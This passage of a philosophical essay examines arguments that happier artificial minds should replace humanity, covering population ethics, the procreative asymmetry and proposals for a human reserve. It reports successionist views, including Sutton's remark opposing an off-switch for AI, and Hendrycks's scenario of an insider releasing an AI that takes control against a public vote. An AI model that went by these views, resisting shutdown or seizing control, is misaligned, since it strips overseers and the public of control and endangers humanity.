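- It could have desires that are strong but cheap to satisfy, such as a passion for number theory.

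These advantages multiply. If a hundred artificial minds could run on the energy one person uses, and each were twice as happy as that person, the same energy would yield two hundred times as much well-being. Shulman and Bostrom's argument does not depend on every advantage being real, and they think that having several makes it more likely that at least one is.

The least certain factor is intensity of feeling. Engineers can measure how much power a machine uses, but nobody knows how to check whether one being's joy is twice as intense as another's, let alone a hundred times. Asking the machine would not settle it, since its makers could program it to give any number.

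Digital minds would also be easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that this is a different sort of advantage, because a super-beneficiary is by definition an individual who gets more from resources than a human does. A million modestly contented programs might have more total well-being than one person, but none of them would be a utility monster. Anyone who thinks that claims belong to individuals may therefore feel less obliged to provide for a million copies of an ordinary mind than for Nozick's monster, which benefits extraordinarily from what it consumes. They would probably also hold whoever made the copies responsible.

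Rejecting utilitarianism would not entirely avoid the problem of super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such beings could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources even if nobody violated anyone's rights. For example, if a government gave grants to those who would benefit most, humans might no longer qualify.

### Is a better life a reason to create it?

Nozick's thought experiment assumes that the utility monster already exists, whereas Shiller's artificial beings have yet to be created. Shiller's argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that these beings would have better lives to the conclusion that we have reason to create them.

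Shiller invites anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to reject one of the assumptions, and suggests three ways to do so. First, a sceptic might deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller finds this "very reasonable", but warns that it does not answer the moral question, so progress in understanding the mind could bring the problem back. Second, a sceptic might hold that humans have irreplaceable value, for instance because we are the product of undirected natural forces, which no artificial being could be by definition. Shiller thinks it would be ad hoc to make naturalness so important. Third, a sceptic might claim that we owe very little to future generations, which Shiller calls an extreme view with few adherents.

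This last way of resisting the argument is open to more people than Shiller suggests. A person can think that we owe a great deal to whoever will live in the future, and still deny that we owe it to anyone to bring them into existence. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If a couple know that any child they conceived would live for two years in agony, they have a powerful reason not to conceive. But if they know that their child would be happy and they do not want children, most people think they may choose not to have any, and few would say that they had let their unconceived child down. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreative asymmetry, on which the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a possible life is no reason to create it.

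If the asymmetry is correct, artificial beings could have lives a thousand times better than ours and this would give us no reason to build them. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* likewise says that if adding happy people to the world is good, we should probably create super-beneficiaries, but if it is not, the answer depends on whether they would benefit those who already exist. They might benefit us. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because something like human life would then continue after our deaths. But people could have artificial offspring for this reason without giving up human children.

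The asymmetry offers humanity only limited support, because it gives us no reason to create happy humans either. Someone who relied on it alone could accept the end of the species without regretting the happy lives that would never begin. Many of its supporters also accept a conditional duty. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a fourteen-year-old girl who wants a baby now, although a child she had years later would have a much better start in life. Most people think she has a reason to wait, even though she would then have a different child. So perhaps nobody has to create anyone, but those who do should prefer the child who would be better off. Shiller could then argue that prospective parents, at least, should choose an artificial child.

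But Parfit's girl is choosing between two children of her own, and either would give her what she wants. An artificial mind wouldn't do that for a woman who wants a human baby. Nor does having the baby stop somebody else from building an artificial mind, except that her child will use some land and energy the artificial mind could have used. Shiller can show that she should give these up only if the artificial mind has a claim on them before it exists, and the asymmetry rules that out.

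The asymmetry is difficult to defend. If the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, one would expect the happiness to count in favour. A common explanation is that a miserable child would have a complaint against its parents, whereas a child who was never conceived cannot complain of missing a happy life. But every couple who try for a baby run a small risk of having a miserable one, and if the likely happiness counted for nothing, that risk would make all parenthood wrong. McMahan's distinction helps, since happiness could cancel the risk without giving anyone a duty to conceive, but critics may suspect that this describes the asymmetry without explaining it.

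If humanity's defenders accept that possible happiness is a reason to create someone, they face a problem, because that reason seems to favour creating happier artificial beings over humans.

*Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin, 2023) goes beyond the asymmetry and uses an anti-natalist argument, which holds that bringing someone into existence is wrong, to conclude that we have an obligation *not* to create super-beneficiaries, particularly since human well-being might be at stake. The danger to humans could be a good reason for caution by itself, but the anti-natalist argument is harder to confine to machines. If it is wrong to create a being that will flourish far more than we do, it is presumably also wrong to create a human baby. If people acted on this, humanity would end anyway, without successors.

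Benatar's version of the argument may count less against creating machines than against having children. Benatar thinks that a life of bliss spoiled by a single pinprick would still harm the person who lived it, because never existing would have spared them the pinprick and deprived nobody of the bliss. A human life always contains pain, but engineers might be able to build a mind that felt none, and Benatar's argument would then not count against creating it.

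### People as containers

Some critics would say the argument goes wrong earlier, by treating people as containers for well-being. The philosopher Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, complained that utilitarians treat individuals like cups and care only about the liquid inside. If that were right, anyone who found cups that held more and took fewer resources to make would have no reason to miss the old ones. But a nurse brings a patient morphine for the patient's sake, not to raise the amount of comfort in the world. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives successionists a related reply, arguing that things are valuable only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

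This objection is strongest against killing. If somebody murdered a contented man and replaced him with a happier one, it would be monstrous to defend the murder by saying that total happiness had risen. But the gentle fade-out involves no killing, and a defender of Shiller can add that artificial beings would be valuable to themselves too, so anyone who dismissed their happiness as a mere quantity would be treating them as containers.

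The objection helps explain the procreative asymmetry. If well-being matters for the sake of the person who has it, then until a person exists, there is nobody for whose sake we should produce well-being. On this view artificial beings could matter as much as humans once they existed, but their future happiness would be no reason to build them. Humans who relied on this defence would have to be careful about what they built, because the defence would not apply to any super-beneficiary that already existed.

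### Who wants AI to take over?

Successionism has prominent supporters, although few of them argue as Shiller does. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly told Elon Musk at a party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that AI might displace us and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports a later interview in which Sutton compared making AI to having children, and said no parent would want a button that could turn their children off. He thought it would be OK for humanity to go if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

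That "if" covers most of what Shiller tries to prove. The appeal to evolution does not help establish it, because evolution, which also produced malaria, has no tendency to produce what is good. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022, puts faith in the universe's tendency to produce more intelligent systems. This isn't Shiller's view either, since Shiller's argument is about well-being, and a galaxy full of brilliant machines that felt nothing would contain none.

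Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closer. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. A Vox reporter attended, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and have experiences of bliss beyond our imagining, we should perhaps let it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would not mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Some attendees hoped to merge with machines instead, and the former congressman Brad Carson told the room that AI should remain a tool.

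Musk's view is harder to determine. In 2014 he hoped on Twitter that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026, responding to a post about what he had called superintelligence in 2014, Musk wrote that spreading it to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

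Torres (2026) collects some reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a new version of the old warning, from someone who still had concerns about AI safety. The post fits either reading, because Musk treats the spread of superintelligence as a success for humanity but doesn't say whether any humans would be around to enjoy it.

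Nobody has a reliable count of successionists. The most widely cited numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who wrote in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, seemed to feel "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". Critch based these figures on personal conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. Many of these colleagues had said that humanity probably did not deserve to survive, but they may not be typical of the field, and a person who says such a thing in conversation might not act on it.

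A small group could still have influence. Critch estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand the economy to machines, until industries no longer supply what humans need and humanity dies of pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of humans to tolerate this process and gain power as it continues. Shiller's argument would not justify this outcome, which would be nothing like the gentle fade-out.

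### The charge against utilitarians

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks worries less about people like Verdon than about kind and conscientious utilitarians. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being and has no preference for humans should want super-beneficiaries to replace us. He thinks this view is common among influential people at AI companies and calls it an "insider threat".

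Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge of society. A utilitarian at an AI company might regret all the machine happiness this would prevent. Even without wanting humanity to die out, they might release an AI that could take control, accepting some risk of human extinction for the sake of a much larger total of happiness. A plan to leave humans a small share of the resources would then be little comfort, because nobody could guarantee that the AI would stick to it.

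The logic of this example is sound, but Hendrycks has less evidence about what people at AI companies would do. He points to marriages, a shared house and careers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. These ties show that these people know one another and perhaps share a general outlook. Hendrycks acknowledges that possibly none of them endorses human extinction.

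He also cites higher figures from Critch than those in the 2024 post: about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and another 10 per cent because AI will be "morally superior". Hendrycks treats the larger group as evidence of utilitarian thinking. But someone could admire AI for being more honest than we are, or think humanity deserves extinction, without caring about total well-being.

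Utilitarians have several answers. *The standard case for delaying AI* concedes that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long term has no built-in preference for a human future over an AI one, but its author thinks human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive when it happened. This is a good reason to avoid a violent end, though on utilitarian principles a large enough gain for the machines could outweigh it, and it hardly applies if humanity dies out gradually and painlessly.

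Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian whom Hendrycks criticises, proposes in an essay written as Bentham's Bulldog that we hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and can change their minds. His proposal concerns who should make decisions, so humans could adopt it and still continue to have children. Hendrycks could reply that humanity's future would then depend on what the AI concluded, and that it might find Shiller's argument convincing.

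Utilitarians can also object that Hendrycks relies too heavily on how appalling the conclusion is. Slave owners would have been appalled to learn that their slaves' happiness counted as much as their own, but the principle was still right. The example shows that an impartial theory can be correct even when it is unwelcome, but not that it is correct here. Abolition made life better for people who already existed and were suffering, whereas replacement would make room for beings who do not exist yet. One can reject replacement and still accept that those beings would count as much as us if they existed.

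## How the answer changes with the theory of value

Two people can accept all of Shiller's assumptions about technology and still disagree about replacement because they have different ideas of what is good. One may think that only happiness counts, while the other thinks knowledge counts too. Or they may agree about what makes a single life good but add lives up differently, so that only one of them prefers a billion good lives to a million excellent ones.

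Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide. One unit supports a million humans, whose lives together contain 1 unit of well-being. The same unit could instead support ten million artificial minds, each a hundred times as well off as a human, for a total of 1,000 units of well-being. If the value of a world is its total well-being, a world of only humans is worth 100 and a world of only artificial minds is worth 100,000. But to calculate a figure like 1,000, we must first decide what well-being is.

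### What makes a life go well

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. Equal pleasures count equally whoever has them, so a hedonist would see no loss if conscious machines replaced humans and enjoyed themselves as much as we do. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use evolution to argue that machines might enjoy themselves a great deal more. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose every chance of having offspring, whereas no single meal matters that much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains far more intense than our best pleasures, but an engineer could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as those pains.

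Hedonism also supports replacing the artificial minds of the gentle fade-out, who have novels and love affairs, if something else would produce more pleasure. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses "hedonium", a hypothetical arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. It would contain love affairs only if they were the most efficient source of pleasure. A hedonist who replaces humans with happier artificial people should therefore expect to replace those people with hedonium later. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt hedonism.

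Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. On these theories too, machines could do better than we do, because designers could choose what the machines want. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would deny that satisfying this desire makes a life go better, just as they would for an obsession with counting blades of grass. But designers could avoid this objection by giving minds a strong desire for friendship and knowledge, and a virtual world in which both were easy to provide.

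It is less clear that fulfilling a desire improves anything if the desire was created just to be fulfilled. A host who gave all his guests an itch and then scratched it would not improve the party. If we should satisfy the desires people have but gain nothing by creating new ones to satisfy, we have no reason to build the star-lovers. On this view we have no reason to create more humans either, so it undercuts the argument for replacing humanity but doesn't give humanity a reason to continue.

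Desire theories also make it hard to compare how strongly different beings want things. A woman's choices can show that she wants a concert ticket more than a new coat, but not that she wants it a thousand times more than her neighbour does. Shulman and Bostrom mention methods that avoid this problem by giving every being's preferences equal weight. Machines could not then outweigh us by wanting things more intensely, although they could still do so by outnumbering us. However, these methods might give a mind as simple as a thermostat the same weight as a person.

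Objective list theories hold that several goods, usually including knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral virtue, improve a life beyond the pleasure they bring. Shulman and Bostrom think machines could surpass us in each. An artificial mind could keep up more friendships for far longer. It could also be created with a perfect motivation to do right, whereas every human adult has done some wrong. On one account, the best achievements are those that require the most intricate plans, and by that standard a mind that never gets tired or distracted would achieve more than any human.

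Torres traces the idea that many such goods would vanish with us to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator has survived a plague and lists what has gone: poetry, music, philosophy, laughter. Nobody is left to laugh in Shelley's world, but the fade-out leaves artificial minds that understand jokes. A list theory gives a reason for humans to continue existing only if the list includes a good that machines could not have. "Human friendship" would qualify by definition, but we would need to explain why it is better than an equally devoted friendship between machines. Knowing from the inside what it is like to grow up and grow old in a human body is a better candidate, though an engineer might give an artificial mind a childhood and a body that ages.

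Perfectionism is more favourable to humans. It holds that a being flourishes by developing the capacities characteristic of its kind, as an oak does by growing tall and a wolf by hunting with its pack. Only humans can flourish as humans, so replacing them would end one kind of flourishing even if it began another. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind could also have a nature to fulfil, set by its makers or by whatever process produced it. But they admit that it is hard to say what radically superhuman flourishing would be. If flourishing means fully realising one's own nature, a good human life may already be close to the maximum. Artificial minds could not then be a hundred times better off than we are. The same resources would still support ten times as many of them, so their advantage in total value would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to about 10.

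These theories seldom conflict today, because money, health and education benefit people according to all of them. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that they would conflict once a civilisation could design its own members. A galaxy of machines in permanent bliss, with no friendships and nothing to strive for, could be nearly perfect if hedonism is true and nearly worthless if a list theory is. Hedonism also implies that a galaxy of scholars and devoted friends might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

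### Intelligence and complexity

Accelerationists want to maximise intelligence, complexity and the use of energy, according to Hendrycks's AI Frontiers essay, so their theory of value is not about well-being. Verdon, for example, argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". On this theory the figures of 1 and 1,000 are irrelevant, because value depends on how much intelligence each unit of resources supports. If a superintelligence gets more intelligence out of a unit than a million humans do, humans can be replaced without loss, even if the superintelligence feels nothing.

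That is hard to believe as a theory of what is good for its own sake. It makes a machine that calculates digits of pi, with nobody to care about the result, more valuable than a village of happy people. People value intelligence largely for what it lets them understand and do, and most parents would not think a child's life worth less because she was slow at school. Energy use is an even stranger measure of value, because a forest fire would count as more valuable than a library.

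A theory that values complexity might even favour keeping humans. A billion copies of one artificial mind are not much more complex than the original, because describing them all takes only a description of the original and an instruction to repeat it. A planet with people, languages and coral reefs takes much longer to describe. An accelerationist who valued complexity might therefore keep such a planet. But a superintelligence could probably build something more complex from the same materials, which would remove this reason for keeping it.

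### Adding lives together

On the total view, it is best to give all 100 units to artificial minds, and it does not matter how the 100,000 units of well-being are divided among individuals. On other views, the division matters a great deal. The table shows three ways of reaching that total. An ordinary human life counts as 1, and the other figures are in millions.

| Who gets the 100 units | Lives | Well-being per life | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 0.5 |
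|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Blissful minds | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 99,500 |
| Minds as happy as humans | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| A crowd of barely happy minds | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | −400,000 |

The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per life. The blissful minds have a hundred times our well-being per life, but the minds as happy as humans only tie with us, and the barely happy crowd is worse. So an advantage of 1,000 to 1 in efficiency does not settle the matter for someone who cares about the average. But the average view gives humans no lasting security, because once the blissful minds exist, every additional human lowers the average, even one who is happy and takes no resources to support. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2021) illustrates how odd this is. If one person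 is alone in the universe, the average view implies that adding a professor whose life is excellent, but very slightly worse than that person's, makes the world worse.

On a critical-level view, a life adds value only insofar as its well-being exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if the person is glad to be alive. With the level at 0.5, replacing humans with the barely happy crowd would make the world much worse, while replacing them with either of the other groups would make it much better. But if the level were 2, human lives would fall below it too. The human world would then score −100, so an empty planet would be better.

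The barely happy crowd is also a version of the best-known objection to the total view. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any given population of people with wonderful lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who finds it repugnant has a reason to resist replacement by the crowd, but that reason doesn't apply to the blissful minds, who are both happier and more numerous than us.

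Giving more weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, can still favor blissful minds over humans. A prioritarian might count the square root of each life's well-being, so that a life a hundred times better than ours counts only ten times as much. But the resources that support one human could support ten blissful minds, whose combined value would be a hundred times that of the human.

Nobody has found a way of adding up lives that avoids every such difficulty. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, reports a series of proofs that no theory can satisfy every principle on certain lists of attractive ones. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition one is most willing to give up. A consequence that most people hate is not enough to rule out the total view or any of its rivals.

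### Outcomes that are worse for nobody

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. The people in the fade-out are content, and humans who are never born cannot be worse off, so replacement makes nothing worse. Torres notes that Narveson drew the same conclusion about extinction in general and held that we have no obligation to keep humanity going if everyone freely decides not to have children.

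But if an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, replacement does not make the outcome better either, because the minds that enjoy the 100,000 units of well-being would not otherwise have existed.

A strict person-affecting theorist must say that worlds with different inhabitants cannot be compared, because calling the human world and the artificial one equally good leads to a contradiction. If every mind in the artificial world were twice as happy, that world would be better, because it would be better for each of them. If the original artificial world were exactly as good as the human one, the happier version would also have to be better than the human world. But the theory rules this out, because there is nobody for whom it would be better than the human world. Treating the worlds as incomparable blocks the claim that we ought to make way for machines, but it also means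 that a world of humans is no better than a world of machines.

Most people do not accept a view this strict. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, because of the non-identity problem, it would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They suggest that a weaker version may appeal to more people. It would give extra weight to harm to existing people and still give some weight to the happiness of new people. But with a gap of 1,000 to 1, the extra weight would have to be very large to change the result.

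As with the procreative asymmetry, the protection disappears once the machines exist. Shulman and Bostrom observe that extra hardware would let an existing machine mind run faster, so even a strict person-affecting theorist would have to accept that such a mind would gain far more from a unit of resources than humans would.

### Suffering and Benatar's asymmetry

A single figure for well-being doesn't show how much suffering a life contains. Suppose humans get 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering from each unit of resources, for a net well-being of 1. A human world with 100 units of resources then contains 200 units of suffering. On a suffering-focused view, which gives priority to reducing suffering, replacing us with painless minds would be an improvement. Minds that get 1,003 units of happiness and 3 of suffering from each unit of resources would have the same net well-being of 1,000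 per unit, but their world would contain 300 units of suffering, so it would be worse than ours.

On the philosopher Simon Knutsson's view, however, neither of these worlds is the best one, because adding beings never makes things better in itself and the best possible population is zero. Torres quotes Knutsson as saying that he would not call an empty world good, even though he thinks no world could be better. Someone with this view would find the fade-out itself acceptable, but once machines replaced humans, whether it remained acceptable would depend on whether the machines ever suffered.

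Giving special weight to bad lives does not always imply that an empty world is best. Shulman and Bostrom describe a view on which we have no general duty to create happy beings but must make sure that the future as a whole contains more good than bad. On this view, if somebody is going to create miserable minds whatever we do, we might have a duty to create super-beneficiaries to offset them.

Benatar concludes that humanity should end because he thinks it is always better never to have existed. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore clearly better with respect to pain, and he thinks existing has no real advantage with respect to pleasure.

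The step about pleasure is the weakest. Something can be not bad and still be less good than the alternative, as a tolerable evening at home is less good than a wonderful party. Benatar answers with an example of two people. One often falls ill but recovers quickly. The other never falls ill, and so is no worse off for lacking the ability to recover quickly. This analogy fits only if pleasure, like quick recovery, is good only as a remedy. Some pleasures are like that, such as taking off tight shoes, but enjoying a view or a joke does not seem to remedy anything.

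If Benatar is right, humans could disappear without loss, even if nothing replaced them. His argument gives no reason to build painless minds either, because if they never existed, nobody would be deprived of their 100,000 units of pleasure.

### When more of the same adds less

Thomas Aquinas wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Anyone who agrees may think that a world with both humans and machines is better than a world with machines alone, even if each machine is better off than any human.

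Some philosophers think the value of extra lives depends on how many people already exist. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Adding a thousand people would have great value if only two thousand existed, but very little if ten billion did. Such theories are called variable-value views. *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online textbook, explains that they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

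If humans and artificial minds form a single population, variable-value views count against adding humans, because once there are a billion blissful minds, another human adds almost nothing to the value that comes from population size and lowers average well-being. Hurka's idea supports keeping humans only if they count as a separate population, because then the first few thousand humans are valuable however many machines there are.

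Variable-value views can also depart only so far from the total view. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), Spears and Stefánsson start from the modest assumption that adding someone with an excellent life by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, does not make the world worse. They also assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future. A variable-value view can then respect the first assumption only if it gives so much weight to the number of people that it implies many instances of the Repugnant Conclusion. They conclude that the two leading versions are "nearly totalist". If they are right, someone who adopts one of these versions to avoid the total view's verdict on replacement may end up with much the same verdict.

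Other theories value variety directly. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, the same number of people are all exact copies of the happiest person in the first. Most familiar theories favour the copies. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member would improve it, since some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. The improved world would then have the same levels of well-being as the world of copies, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.

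MacAskill finds this hard to accept, and compares it to a choice within one life. Few people would choose to relive their single best moment for ever over having many different wonderful experiences, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience is a lamp that lights its own spot and a little of the area around it, and the brighter a spot already is, the less another lamp adds. In this picture, the value of a world depends on how brightly the whole wheel is lit, so after enough near-identical experiences, a new kind of experience adds more value than another repeat.

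On this view, an all-human world would be a poor use of the 100 units. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that a future with a huge variety of joyful lives could still miss most of the possible value if all of them were inspired by human ones. But a world of only machines would also lose some value if none of its lives were like human ones.

Humans may not be the only beings who can have human kinds of experience. If the kind of experience is what matters, an artificial mind with a human sort of childhood and sense of humour would add the same variety as a human, perhaps with a thousandth of the resources. Variety then gives us a reason to preserve human ways of living but not *Homo sapiens*, unless some human experiences depend on having a biological body.

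Shiller makes a related reply to the claim that we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve pandas and blue whales. Humans are rather alike, and the same resources could support artificial beings that differ far more from one another. Shiller also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more varied. And if the survival of the species has some value, a few small communities should be enough to ensure it.

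### How large should the human share be?

Suppose human flourishing and artificial flourishing are separate goods, each with diminishing returns, so that neither can simply stand in for the other. If h is the number of units that humans receive, one way to write the value of the world is

value = w × log(h) + v × log(1,000 × (100 − h)),

where w and v are the weights of human and artificial flourishing. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the quantity doubles, so going from one million people to two million adds as much as going from fifty million to a hundred million. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the efficiency advantage of 1,000 adds the same fixed amount however we divide the resources. It makes the world better but has no effect on the best division.

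The division is best when moving a little more to either side would gain nothing, which happens when w/h = v/(100 − h). Humans therefore get w/(w + v) of the resources. Weights of 1 and 99 give humans 1 per cent, and equal weights give them half, even if the machines are a million times more efficient than we are.

This result depends on how quickly returns diminish. With equal weights and square roots instead of logarithms, the best human share is 1/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.1 per cent, if machines are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. It falls to 0.01 per cent if they are 10,000 times as efficient. On the total view, where returns do not diminish, the best human share is zero.

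Using logarithms also builds in the very strong assumption that no amount of artificial happiness could make up for the end of humanity, because log(h) falls without limit as h approaches zero. If we use log(1 + h) for humans and make the same change for machines, extinction becomes a limited loss. With weights of 1 and 99, the best human share then drops from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and with weights of 1 and 101 it is zero. The formula gives the consequences of treating humanity as a separate good of a certain importance, but it is not evidence that humanity is such a good.

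We also need a reason to count exactly two goods. Artificial minds could come in a thousand kinds, as different from one another as they are from us. If each kind were a separate good with the same weight as humanity, the logarithmic formula would give humans a 1/1,001 share. Dividing minds into humans and everyone else comes naturally to humans but might seem arbitrary to a machine.

Diminishing returns may have little effect on the largest scale. Forethought argues that the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If diminishing returns apply to the value of the universe as a whole, then whatever we add is tiny compared with what is already there, and each addition is worth almost as much as the last, roughly as on the total view.

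### Leaving humans a small share

People with very different theories might still agree on a policy. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. In their example, the last policy leaves humans with 0.01 units of resources, enough for 10,000 people. Super-beneficiaries would have turned those resources into 10 units of well-being, so the total falls from 100,000 to about 99,990, and a supporter of the total view still gets 99.99 per cent of what she wants.

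Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world astronomically richer than it is now, so they think that ordinary humans too might get more than 90 per cent of what they want, even with only a ten-thousandth of the resources. According to Forethought, we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and 0.01 per cent of that is two million. That would be easily enough to satisfy most people's hopes for their families and their species.

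Bostrom had already proposed something similar in *Superintelligence*. He considered what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true: it would be best to turn the universe into hedonium, including the atoms in our brains. Häggström quotes his suggestion that we might agree to this for almost everything but set aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". About a hundred billion other galaxies would be devoted to pleasure, so reserving one for humans would reduce well-being in the example by about a millionth of a unit out of 100,000. Bostrom would let the inhabitants of the preserve develop into "beatific posthuman spirits", so even there *Homo sapiens* might not last.

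These compromises work because the two sides value resources differently. A supporter of the total view values each additional galaxy as much as the last, so she cares about what percentage of all resources she gets. Most other people care a great deal about the first planet and hardly at all about the millionth galaxy. A small reserve also satisfies someone who wants some human variety, and it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure which theory is true.

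The reserve does not satisfy everyone. Someone who wanted as many happy humans as possible would get a ten-thousandth of what she hoped for. If humans and AIs are given equal weight, and the value each gets from resources grows logarithmically, humans should get half the resources. Benatar would object to any reserve in which people went on having children.

Someone who thinks that the value of happiness has an upper limit could also object. Forethought describes views on which the good things in the universe can add up only to a certain limit, while the bad things count separately. Suppose a utopia around one star would already get us halfway to the limit. Then a single star system as bad as that utopia is good would remove about half of the future's potential value, however much happiness there was elsewhere. Forethought estimates that we could affect 10^22 stars, so a reserve of 0.01 per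 cent would contain about 10^18, and one such system among them would be enough to cause that loss. On such a view, a human reserve would be acceptable only if it were almost free of suffering.

Even if everyone accepts the division, they still have to stick to it, which Shulman and Bostrom consider harder than describing a good compromise. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income. If rapidly multiplying digital minds have an equal claim to it, the payments will shrink until humans cannot live on them. And if every mind has a vote, the digital minds will outvote humans in every election about the humans' reserve.

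One solution is to limit how fast digital minds can reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be fair, since we would probably adopt similar limits if humans could have a baby every few minutes. They also compare human privileges to the support that societies give to disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Another solution is to design the new minds to support the arrangement. That would make it more stable, but many people would be uneasy about parents who engineered their children to defend the parents' property rights, and it is not obvious why doing this to digital minds would be better.

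### When survival and the total conflict

In his AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium and argues that it hides what utilitarians would do if they had to choose. In the example, the total view permits a reserve because the loss is only 10 units, not because humans are worth keeping. If the people in the reserve died out painlessly and machines took over their resources, the total would go up. A strict supporter of the total view would therefore give up nothing to prevent this, except for the sake of the people already alive or because humans were useful in some other way.

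Hendrycks's case of a public vote to limit the power of AI is a conflict of this kind. Suppose the limits would keep humanity safe but reduce the total from 100,000 to 50,000, and that without them there is a 30 per cent chance that humans will die out. On the total view we should remove the limits, even if the chance were 99 per cent. Forethought gives a more extreme case, in which one option guarantees a utopia confined to our solar system and the other offers a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future across the universe, and otherwise extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better, and would still be better if the utopia filled the entire Milky Way.

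Some theories that support a human reserve are nearly as unhelpful in a conflict. When value grows with the square root of resources, the best human share was 0.1 per cent, but keeping humans adds only a twentieth of one per cent to the world's value. Giving the machines 0.1 per cent more resources would fully make up for our extinction. So a theory can support keeping humans only as long as doing so takes very few resources.

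A utilitarian can reply that she is not certain of her theory. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in the total view and 10 per cent confident that the survival of humanity matters above everything else. If she treats losing humanity under the second theory as equally serious to losing everything under the first, she should give up as much as 11 per cent of the total to keep humans safe, far more than a reserve that takes up 0.01 per cent.

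But the figure of 11 per cent comes from treating the two losses as equally serious, and there is no agreed way to compare stakes across theories. Forethought criticises methods that assign the best possible future the same value on every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under such a method, someone who learned this would have to give the total view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about things of a fixed size, which seems absurd. If she instead lets the stakes grow with the universe, the total view may dominate her decisions even if she thinks it is probably false. Uncertainty therefore helps humanity in a real conflict only if the theories that favour humans can still influence the decision however large the universe is.

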